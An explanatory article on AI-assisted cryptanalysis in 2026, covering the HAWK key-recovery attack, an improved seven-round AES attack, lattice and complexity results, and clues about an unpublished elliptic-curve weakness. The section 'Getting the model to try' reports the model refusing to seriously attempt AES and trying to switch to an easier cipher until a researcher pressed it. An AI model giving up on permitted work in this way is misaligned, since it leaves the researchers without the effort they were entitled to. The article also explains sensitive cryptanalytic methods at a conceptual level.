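Anthropic announced that the attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The paper starts from 2^62, which makes the factor about 17 million. Anthropic also said that the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. The estimates for the whole attack show a smaller reduction, partly because they use a cautious upper limit on the number of searches. Using a method closer to the one HAWK's designers used, Straznickas and Weis get about 2^81 for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024, which is close to the halving Anthropic described.

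HAWK-512 was supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST estimates would take about 2^143 gates. The attack takes 2^108 operations, which is well below that target but still more than anyone can carry out. Because the attack takes exponential time, larger keys would restore the lost security.

HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 as a practice target for cryptanalysts and never intended it for use. Straznickas and Weis recovered the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each in a few hours on a 96-core server (about 3 hours and 42 minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*). They did not try HAWK-512, where a single search would take about 140 billion times as much work by the estimate in the table. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, and Anthropic says it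 does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

### A new combination of known tools

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy wrongly rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack.

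The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The supervisor mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. Straznickas and Weis say they mainly directed, organised and verified the AI's work. They also thank the HAWK team for helping them credit earlier research properly, which they say is harder when an AI has done much of the work.

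The attack drew on a good deal of that earlier research. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that it extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Saarinen (2026) similarly wrote in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. Van Gent and Pulles had shown how to get from a symmetry to the key, and Léo Ducas, another member of the team, had published the method for searching the lattice. The remaining steps were to find a usable symmetry and combine these methods.

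That makes the mathematics less surprising, but it should worry anyone who relies on a lightly studied scheme. The last major ingredient had been public for about a year, and some of the people best placed to use it had designed HAWK. Green thinks AI is especially good at this kind of thorough search through known techniques. Many other schemes have been studied less than HAWK, so they may have similar gaps.

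Cong Ling, whose group had also been attacking HAWK, went further and told NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". The group had presented a method that might have reduced the problem to a search in dimension n, about twice the dimension that Claude's attack needs. This comparison is good evidence that Claude outpaced specialists on one problem. But HAWK dates only from 2022, and the gains against much older ciphers such as AES have been far smaller.

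### HAWK's withdrawal

NIST states on the competition's official page, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, that the submission team has withdrawn HAWK. Saarinen dates the withdrawal to 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. SC Media UK wrote that HAWK remained a candidate, and Straznickas and Weis call it one in their paper, but both statements are out of date.

The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) reported that the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the public posting, and that another cryptographer had confirmed the attack within about five hours. The designers had more time to consider it because Anthropic had sent it to them in June.

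They could have tried to repair the scheme. Anthropic says that doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but remove many of the reasons for choosing it. Straznickas and Weis also identify number systems in which the new symmetry does not exist, but they estimate that even there a weaker version of the attack would reduce the search dimension by about 28%.

None of the eight remaining candidates uses lattices. NIST runs these competitions to find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme, as happened here.

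### How the attack on seven-round AES works

AES-128 encrypts 16 bytes at a time, arranged in a four-by-four square, in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows of the square, mixes the four bytes in each column, and combines the result with 16 bytes derived from the key. The last round skips the mixing. The best published attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

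The new attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which uses memory to save time. Suppose someone encrypts a message twice, with two 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take up to 2^112 attempts. An attacker who has the message and its encryption can instead encrypt the message under all 2^56 possible first keys and store the results in a table. She then decrypts the ciphertext under each second key and looks for a match in the table. This takes about 2^57 steps, but she needs room for 2^56 entries.

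For seven-round AES, the table covers the middle four rounds. The attacker considers 256 inputs to those rounds, identical except for one byte that takes every possible value, and follows one byte of the output, which gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. Later researchers reduced the table to about 2^88 entries by choosing pairs of messages that differ in a particular way.

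The attacker prepares this table in advance. She then guesses the parts of the key needed to undo the outer three rounds, calculates the list that each guess implies, and looks for it in the table. A wrong guess almost never produces a match. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013) describes the best earlier version, which takes about 2^99 steps.

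### Removing one guess

Each key byte the attacker has to guess can multiply her work by 256. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one of these bytes affects only the order of the list. They replaced the list with a count of how often each value appears, which is the same in any order. A summary like this that doesn't depend on the unknown byte is called a fingerprint.

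Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that removes the need to guess a second key byte, at the other end of the middle rounds, and called it a "Möbius Bridge". This byte is harder to eliminate because it passes through the S-box and changes the values themselves. But the S-box follows a simple formula, which takes the reciprocal of a byte in a number system with 256 elements and then applies a fixed scrambling step. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, 2026) explains how the model used that formula. After some rearrangement, the attacker's list matches the one behind the correct table entry, except that every value has been multiplied by one unknown number and then had a second unknown number added.

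An example with ordinary numbers shows how to cancel both unknowns. Multiplying each number in the list 2, 5, 11 by 3 and adding 4 gives 10, 19, 37. The gaps in the first list are 3 and 6, and those in the second are 9 and 18. In both lists, the second gap is twice the first. Subtracting one number from the next removes the added 4, and dividing one gap by the other removes the multiplier 3. The real fingerprint combines every pair of values, so it doesn't depend on their order either.

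### How much faster the attack is

With one fewer guess, the attacker has 2^88 cases to test instead of 2^96, which is 256 times fewer. But the most direct way to calculate the fingerprint takes about 2^19 operations per case, which would have made the whole attack slightly slower than the old one, so the model had to find shortcuts. With the basic shortcuts, the attack takes about 2^91.4 steps, roughly 200 times fewer than the old attack. With all of them, it takes 2^89.3, roughly 800 times fewer.

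The higher figure exceeds 256 because some of the shortcuts would also speed up the old attack. Nasr and Carlini timed the main steps of both attacks on a real processor. By these timings, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the old one as published, and about 115 times faster than the old one with the same shortcuts. Green had questioned whether the improvement on paper would hold in practice. The timings suggest that most of it would, although nobody can run the full attack to confirm this.

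The main obstacle, however, is the amount of data required. The attacker still needs the encryptions of 2^105 plaintexts of her choice, all under the same key. A device producing a billion billion encryptions a second would need about 1.3 million years to supply them. This requirement has not changed, so, as Nasr and Carlini acknowledge, the attack's overall complexity has not improved. They also describe a variant that balances time, memory and data, reducing the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5.

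The attack does not extend to full AES-128, which has three more rounds. It works because undoing one round at the end requires only a few bytes of the key. AES mixes its data so quickly that undoing another round would require all 16 bytes of a round key, and guessing those is as much work as trying every key. Extending the table to cover more of the middle rounds would make it far too large. Green called the AES result much less interesting than the HAWK one, and a modest improvement on work from 2013.

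### Getting the model to try

At first Mythos Preview would not seriously try to attack AES. It wrote that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tended to assume the problem was impossible and needed a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to tell them to look for new ideas, and the agents found some that helped against six-round AES.

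The researcher next suggested seven rounds and sent three more substantive messages over the following days. In these, the researcher told the model to stop looking for simple attacks, stopped it from switching to a different cipher, and finally encouraged it to keep looking for something difficult. Three days later, the model found the Möbius Bridge. By the time it had refined the attack, it had written about a billion tokens (words or parts of words), at a cost of roughly $100,000.

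Nasr and Carlini say that the model discovered the improvements completely autonomously. That fairly describes the mathematics, since none of the messages contained a technical hint. But a person chose the target, built the system the model worked in and repeatedly refused to let it settle for an easier problem. Without that persistence, the early runs would have looked like evidence that AI could not improve on the 2013 attack. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) also notes that the model did not decide for itself to study AES or publish a result.

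### LEA, Serpent and other ciphers

Anthropic then tried other ciphers. Its practical attack on 13-round LEA is a much larger improvement than its attack on AES. The company had not yet worked out exactly how much data the LEA attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or how well the attack extends to 14 rounds.

Mythos Preview also found a practical way to recover the key from six rounds of Serpent-128, a cipher with 32 rounds. Earlier published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. The remaining 26 rounds leave a very large safety margin. Against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, the model improved existing attacks by less than a factor of ten.

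Anthropic announced these results without full papers, so outsiders have less to examine than they do for HAWK and AES.

### Checking took longer than finding

The HAWK attack is easy to test, because anyone can run the published code and see whether the recovered key produces valid signatures. The AES attack can't be tested this way because it takes too much computation to run. The model needed tens of hours to produce the central idea, but Nasr and Carlini spent several hundred hours, over nearly a month, verifying the attack. Neither specializes in this kind of cryptography, so they spent part of that time learning the subject.

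The researchers first ran the full attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight random keys they tried. They then ran it on real seven-round AES with two kinds of help that an attacker would not have. They used the secret key to pick a suitable pair of messages, and they built the one correct table entry directly instead of building the whole table. With that help, the attack recovered all 50 keys they tried. In another test, they tried all 4.3 billion values for four bytes of the key, and only the correct value matched.

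They also produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. It shows that false matches are extremely rare if the attacker compares complete fingerprints and wrong guesses behave randomly. But the real attack stores only the first 13 bytes of each fingerprint, and the proof assumes the random behaviour without establishing it. The authors rely on their experiments for both points. Green had warned more generally that a machine-checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and that a human expert often has to judge whether that statement is the right one.

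Several of the cryptographers who developed the earlier attacks, including Derbez, Dunkelman and Shamir, commented on a draft. Their comments and the experiments make a serious error unlikely. But few results will get that much attention, and Green says models are better at producing work that looks correct than work that is correct. Nasr and Carlini estimate that they could have finished the paper about ten times faster if software could check such attacks automatically.

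AI can also speed up the checking. In June 2026 Ling and three colleagues published a different attack on HAWK. They argued that, if four unproven assumptions held, an ordinary computer could recover HAWK's keys in polynomial time, meaning the work would grow only moderately as the keys got longer. Saarinen used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to build a working model of the attack, with a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. One essential step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version with n = 8, and in none of 51 trials with n = 16. He traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published his analysis on 5 July, ten days after the original paper. Ling later accepted that one of the assumptions was invalid.

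## What AI's mathematical proofs mean for encryption

The failed polynomial-time attack on HAWK was a claim about how quickly an attacker's work grows as keys get longer. In October and November 2026, AI systems proved several results about this kind of growth, some about problems that researchers had considered hard for decades. Such a proof can be a major advance in mathematics without giving an attacker anything usable.

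### Growth and actual cost

The asymptotic running time of an attack is how the number of steps grows as the key size, n, increases without limit. The concrete running time is the number of steps needed against the key sizes people use. The two can differ greatly. For example, suppose the best known attack on a hypothetical cipher takes 2^(n/2) steps, and someone discovers a new one that takes n^(10·log₂n) steps.

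| Key size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2^64 | 2^490 |
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^640 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^1440 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^1690 |

The old attack is exponential, so doubling the key size n squares the number of steps. The new one is quasi-polynomial, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The new attack is far faster for long enough keys, but it only overtakes the old one at around n = 2,560, where both need about 2^1280 steps. That is far too many to carry out, so the old attack is faster at every key size where either could finish.

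If a later researcher reduced the 10 in the formula to 1, the new attack on a 256-bit key would take only 2^64 steps, few enough to carry out. Theorems about growth often leave such constants unspecified, so someone has to work out separately how many steps an attack would take for a given key size.

### Structured and unstructured lattices

In learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem behind ML-KEM, the attacker sees a large table of numbers. In the unstructured version, every number in the table is random. In the structured version, the first row of each block determines the rest of the block. Each later row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. If the first row is 3, 1, 4, 2, the next is −2, 3, 1, 4, and the one after that is −4, −2, 3, 1.

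ML-KEM builds its table from blocks like this with 256 rows each. The number of blocks along each side, called the rank or k, is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version. The smallest version has a table of 262,144 entries, but only 1,024 numbers determine all of them. This structure makes the arithmetic faster and the keys smaller. Even so, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum*, a key exchange with the middle version takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve exchange. Unstructured lattices need even more data, which gives engineers good reason to avoid them.

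An attacker might exploit the pattern too, but the most practical attacks ignore it and treat a structured lattice as if it were unstructured (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

### Anthropic's four lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. These results are separate from the unpublished weaknesses that US agencies confirmed in December. One paper gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of the problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic sent the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry.

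The panel concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against both standards than known attacks do. The panel used AI models to help optimise the algorithm and estimate how much computation it needs. Even with assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NIST intends the smallest version of ML-KEM to be as hard to break as AES-128, which takes roughly 2^143 gates. Each quantum operation is also likely to require much more resources than an ordinary one.

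The attack is so slow because its running time is n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the number of rows in a block and poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. If the rank stays fixed and the blocks get bigger, the running time grows slowly. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises the rank and so increases the exponent. If the polynomial were k², for example, going from the smallest version of ML-KEM to the largest would quadruple the exponent, turning 2^1000 into 2^4000.

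The invented formula above has the same general shape, so it gives a rough idea of how much the attack would have to improve. At n = 256, an attack taking 2^1000 steps corresponds to a constant of about 16 instead of 10. The constant would have to fall to about 2 before the attack became competitive with the older ones.

The new attack is more of a concern for Falcon, which NIST calls FN-DSA. Falcon reaches higher security by increasing the degree n from 512 to 1,024, and the attack works best at larger n. Ryan says the result does not break Falcon either, but CIRG's published estimates of the computing resources an attack would need cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

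The other three papers are better news for defenders. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes them as supporting the security of lattice-based encryption. CIRG says more specifically that they strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which none of NIST's lattice standards use. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured systems. The strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they spent.

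### How much confidence to lose

*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic said the quantum algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company still calls them two of "the strongest public key algorithms available", according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

A modest loss of confidence seems right. Claimed quantum attacks on lattices have a poor record. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) describes one that failed eight days later, when two researchers independently found a mistake. Another appeared in the summer of 2026, and *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by mid-August three researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work, even with a repaired analysis. A computer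 has checked Lean versions of Anthropic's proofs, so they are much less likely to fail this way.

The proofs also undermine a common argument for structured lattices. In June, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein quoted and disputed a version of it in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. This defence of ML-KEM held that no known attack exploiting the module structure beats generic methods at the sizes in use. The new algorithm does not contradict that claim, because it is slower at those sizes, but it shows that the structure helps a quantum attacker at large enough sizes. Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, had already found a smaller gap at realistic sizes, where some attacks on structured lattices beat the corresponding attacks on unstructured ones.

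Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, went further in *Now It Can Be Told*, writing that cryptographers could no longer consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, and that impractical constants "very often are improved". He posted this before the paper came out. In a later update, quoted by Tsai, he added that the computing resources the attack needs are also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but leaves open whether this will reduce the computing resources needed to break the standards.

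Systems rarely use these schemes alone, which Aaronson also found somewhat reassuring, but this mainly helps against attacks by ordinary computers. About 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually combined with an older method such as an elliptic-curve exchange. The older method protects the data if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. But a quantum computer capable of running Anthropic's attack could also run Shor's algorithm, which would break the elliptic-curve exchange. Recorded traffic that must stay secret for decades therefore depends on ML-KEM alone for protection against such a computer.

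There are also asymptotic results for unstructured lattices and other alternatives. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, 2026) describes an attack on some forms of unstructured LWE that runs on an ordinary computer. Its exponent is proportional to n/ln ln n, and ln ln n is only about 1.8 when n is 512 and 2.6 when n is a million, so the saving grows extremely slowly. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) describes a quasi-polynomial method for distinguishing the public codes of Classic McEliece, a different post-quantum scheme, from random codes, but this does not break the scheme. None of these results is a reason to stay with RSA or elliptic curves, and CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

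### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, and they use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each of which is true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Better methods had reduced this to roughly 1.31^n, but the exponent was still proportional to n. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero.

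In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved them wrong. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent, divided by n, shrinks towards zero as n grows, as it does when the exponent is n/log n. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that there was a simpler refutation by late November.

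The result matters to cryptographers because an attacker can turn the problem of undoing a function into a 3-SAT puzzle. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates computes a function f from n input bits. The attacker knows the output and wants an input that produces it. She creates one variable for each input bit and one for the output of each gate, then adds conditions that force every gate to behave correctly. For a gate that computes "a and b" and outputs c, three are enough:

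- c is false, or a is true.
- c is false, or b is true.
- c is true, or a is false, or b is false.

Finally, she fixes the circuit's output bits to the values she knows. Any solution to the puzzle then contains an input that gives this output.

The puzzle has n + m variables. If the circuit has linear size, for example never more than 20 gates per input bit, the puzzle has at most 21n variables. An exponent that becomes negligible compared with 21n also becomes negligible compared with n, so the attacker can undo the function in 2^o(n) steps. Therefore, no function with linear-size circuits can require 2^(cn) steps to undo for any fixed c above zero. If the circuit grows like n², the theorem guarantees much less, because an exponent that is negligible compared with n² can still be larger than n, which would make the attack slower than trying every input.

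This rules out an especially strong kind of one-way function, but ordinary one-way functions remain possible. They only need to take longer to undo than any fixed power of n, and 2^(n/log n) grows faster than any such power. Cryptomania, Impagliazzo's name for the world in which strangers can agree on a secret in public, is therefore still possible.

### Why the result does not break AES

An attacker who knows a block of plaintext and its encryption can write AES-128 as a 3-SAT puzzle. A circuit for the cipher needs roughly 30,000 gates, so the puzzle has about 30,000 variables. Only 128 of them represent the key, and nearly all the rest hold intermediate results.

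Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every combination. The version that achieves the paper's main bound needs a puzzle with 2^131071 variables and clauses. The AES puzzle has only about 2^15 (roughly 30,000) variables, so the algorithm would try every combination of them, which would be far slower than trying all 2^128 keys.

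Lowering the threshold would not be enough. An algorithm that solved any puzzle with N variables in exactly 2^√N steps would be far faster than any known algorithm, but it would still take about 2^173 steps on the AES puzzle. To beat a search through the keys, an algorithm would need an exponent below 128, or about 0.0043 per variable. The lattice attacks that use OpenAI's method presumably face a similar obstacle.

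### 3SUM and shortest paths

Earlier in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two other conjectures. The paper simplifies and strengthens a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, which takes about n² steps by simple methods. The all-pairs shortest-paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, which takes about n³ steps by the usual methods. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could reduce either exponent. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

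For a list of a billion numbers, the change in the 3SUM exponent would save less than 2% of the work, even if the new method had no extra overhead. The list would need 2^1250 numbers for the change to halve the work.

Some cryptographers have built schemes on these conjectures, in a field called fine-grained cryptography. These schemes guarantee only that cheating takes noticeably more computation than honest use, not that an attack is impossible in practice. In *Proofs of Work from Worst-Case Assumptions* (2018), for example, Ball and colleagues designed puzzles that force a computer to do a certain amount of work, and based their difficulty on problems including 3SUM and shortest paths. Guarantees based on the old exponents no longer hold, although the loss is tiny at any realistic size. The encryption used by banks, messaging apps and websites does not depend on either conjecture.

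### The Riemann hypothesis and RSA

The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859, was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, and RSA keys are products of two large primes, so people sometimes assume that a proof would break RSA.

The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any given point can differ from a known formula's estimate. An RSA-2048 key is the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each. There are more than 2^1013 primes of that length, and an attacker cannot learn from an accurate count of them which two made a particular key.

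Attackers also never needed to wait for a proof, because any algorithm that runs quickly if the Riemann hypothesis is true ran just as quickly before anyone proved it. Mathematicians have explored the consequences of the hypothesis for more than a century without finding a fast way to factor. The closest connection to factoring is a test that Gary Miller published in 1976, which is guaranteed to recognise primes quickly if a broader form of the hypothesis holds. But the test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and programmers use similar tests to create RSA keys. The new proof might contain ideas that help with factoring, but using them to break RSA would take a separate discovery.

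### If NP-complete problems became easy

A practical solution to 3-SAT would be far more serious. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. The refutation of ETH does not settle this question, because the new algorithms still take longer than any fixed power of n.

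Suppose someone found an algorithm that solved any 3-SAT puzzle with N variables in N² steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the AES puzzle would take about one second. Factoring an RSA-2048 key would mean undoing a multiplication circuit of perhaps six million gates, which would take about ten hours. An attacker could use the same algorithm to recover ML-KEM keys, forge signatures and find collisions in hash functions. The one-time pad would still be secure, but switching between other schemes would not help, because software can quickly check a guessed key or forged signature in all of them. Longer keys would help little, since doubling the size of the puzzle would only quadruple the attacker's work.

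A proof that P equals NP might not give anyone such an algorithm. It could show that a fast method exists without revealing it, or the method could take N^100 steps. For the AES puzzle, that would be about 10^448 steps, far more than trying every key.

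## The unpublished weakness reported in elliptic curves

The AI attacks on HAWK, AES and lattices are public, so outside experts could assess the threat they pose. Nobody can yet do that for the weaknesses that US agencies confirmed in December 2026. No agency or company has officially named the affected algorithms, but most of the indirect evidence points to elliptic curves, particularly 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Curve25519.

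### Adding points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. On a graph it is a smooth curve, symmetrical about the horizontal axis. You add two points by drawing a straight line through them, finding the third place where the line meets the curve, and reflecting that point across the axis. To add a point to itself, you use the tangent at that point as the line.

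Cryptographers apply the same rules to remainders, which turns the smooth curve into a scatter of separate points. Suppose every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The point G = (5, 1) is on the curve, because 5³ + 2×5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 1² is also 1. Doubling G gives 2G = (6, 3). Adding G and 2G then takes three steps:

- The slope of the line through them is (3 − 1)/(6 − 5) = 2.
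- The new x is the slope squared minus both old x values: 4 − 5 − 6 = −7, which is the same as 10.
- The new y is 2 × (5 − 10) − 1 = −11, which is the same as 6.

So 3G = (10, 6). Continuing in this way gives 18 points:

| a | aG | a | aG | a | aG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 7 | (0, 6) | 13 | (16, 4) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | 8 | (13, 7) | 14 | (9, 1) |
| 3 | (10, 6) | 9 | (7, 6) | 15 | (3, 16) |
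| 4 | (3, 1) | 10 | (7, 11) | 16 | (10, 11) |
| 5 | (9, 16) | 11 | (13, 10) | 17 | (6, 14) |
| 6 | (16, 13) | 12 | (0, 11) | 18 | (5, 16) |

The line through G and 18G is vertical and does not meet the curve anywhere else. Mathematicians define the sum of these two points, 19G, as an extra point that behaves like zero. After it the list starts again, so the group has 19 elements.

To agree on a secret, the customer's browser might pick 3 and send (10, 6), while the bank's server picks 9 and sends (7, 6). The browser multiplies the server's point by 3, and the server multiplies the browser's point by 9. Both get 27G, which equals 8G, or (13, 7). An eavesdropper sees both points but needs the 3 or the 9 to compute the secret. Finding either number from its point is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

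With 19 elements, she can read the answer from the table. P-256 has about 2^256 points, so nobody could write down a table for it. The browser doesn't need one, because it can multiply by repeated doubling. For example, it can compute 13G as 8G + 4G + G, which takes three doublings and two additions. A 256-bit secret takes at most about 500 operations.

### Why a 256-bit curve gives 128 bits of security

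An attacker can find the secret much faster than by trying every multiple. Suppose she knows G and the bank's point Q = (16, 4), and wants the secret number a for which Q = aG. She calculates combinations of the two points until two different combinations give the same result. Say 5G + 2Q and 11G + 3Q both give (0, 11). Setting them equal gives Q = −6G. Because 19G counts as zero, −6G is the same as 13G, so a is 13.

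Such repeats turn up surprisingly soon because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of combinations tried. For the same reason, a room of 23 people is more likely than not to contain two who share a birthday. In a group of N elements, the attacker can expect a repeat after about 1.25 × √N combinations. The square root of 2^256 is 2^128, so a 256-bit curve offers about 128 bits of security.

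Storing 2^128 points would be impossible, but in 1978 John Pollard found a method that stores very few. Each point determines which combination to try next, so once the sequence reaches a point it has visited before, it repeats the same loop forever, and the attacker can detect this. A drawing of the path, with its tail and loop, looks like the Greek letter ρ, so the method is called Pollard's rho. Many computers can share the work.

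The largest public attacks have taken far fewer than 2^128 steps. The *Hall of Fame* on ecdlp.live, a site that tracks attempts to break elliptic curves, lists a 131-bit challenge from 1997 as unsolved. Solving it with Pollard's rho would take about 2^65 steps.

Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no method can do much better than the square root if all it does is add points and compare them. A faster attack on P-256 would therefore have to exploit something particular to elliptic curves. Attackers have long had a shortcut for the original Diffie-Hellman method, because they can break ordinary numbers down into small prime factors, so that method needs keys of thousands of bits. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut that works in practice for points on well-chosen curves.

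### What the agencies and companies have confirmed

On 2 December the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

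The next day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST appears to have meant Anthropic's published lattice papers. If so, outsiders can't learn anything about the undisclosed findings from NIST's assurance.

British officials said a little more. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid, and concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

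On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates they found the weaknesses.

As of 8 December, nobody had published the attack. Officials have confirmed that it exists, but outsiders have no method to study or broken key to check. The proposed remedy is to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace key exchange and signatures but not AES or hash functions, so the weaknesses are presumably in public-key cryptography.

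### What the NSA told operators to look for

The most detailed clues come from separate technical advice that the NSA issued to operators of sensitive government systems. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, analysed the advice within hours in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. His analysis does not rely on inside information.

The NSA told operators to record which algorithms they use and to check especially for five types. One was any elliptic curve other than P-384 or P-521, a category that includes P-256. Another was EdDSA, a signature scheme whose usual version, Ed25519, uses a curve equivalent to Curve25519. The third was pairing-based cryptography, which uses curves with an extra operation, usually in groups of about 256 bits. The other two were older methods that have nearly disappeared from the internet.

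RSA was not on the list. For systems that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures, the agency recommended P-384 or RSA with 3072-bit keys, and allowed 2048-bit RSA where older equipment needs it. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a machine to run it, and the agencies reported no breakthrough in building one.

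There is a more innocent explanation. The NSA told operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists, and it had dropped P-256 from those lists long before. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) summarises the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's argument that P-256's omission alone is therefore weak evidence of a new break. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) reports that the 2015 approved list required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA, and suspects that the agency already knew of a weakness. The NSA's reasons in 2015 cannot have included an AI discovery made in 2026.

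Kobeissi's point weakens the inference, but it doesn't explain why RSA was treated differently. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that RSA-2048, which is supposed to be weaker than P-256, is also missing from the approved lists, yet the NSA did not tell operators to look for it. Garrett suggests that some old equipment may support nothing better than RSA-2048, while the NSA may not know of any that supports P-256 but not P-384. If that isn't the reason, the obvious explanation is that P-256 is now weaker than RSA-2048.

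Google's plans for its Chrome browser fit the second explanation better. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, but it will keep trusting their RSA-2048 keys. It will still accept P-256 keys from individual websites, although it no longer accepts RSA-1024 keys. Garrett, who says he is not a cryptographer, guesses from this that P-256 is now stronger than RSA-1024 but weaker than RSA-2048. By NIST's usual estimates, that would be about 80 to 112 bits of security.

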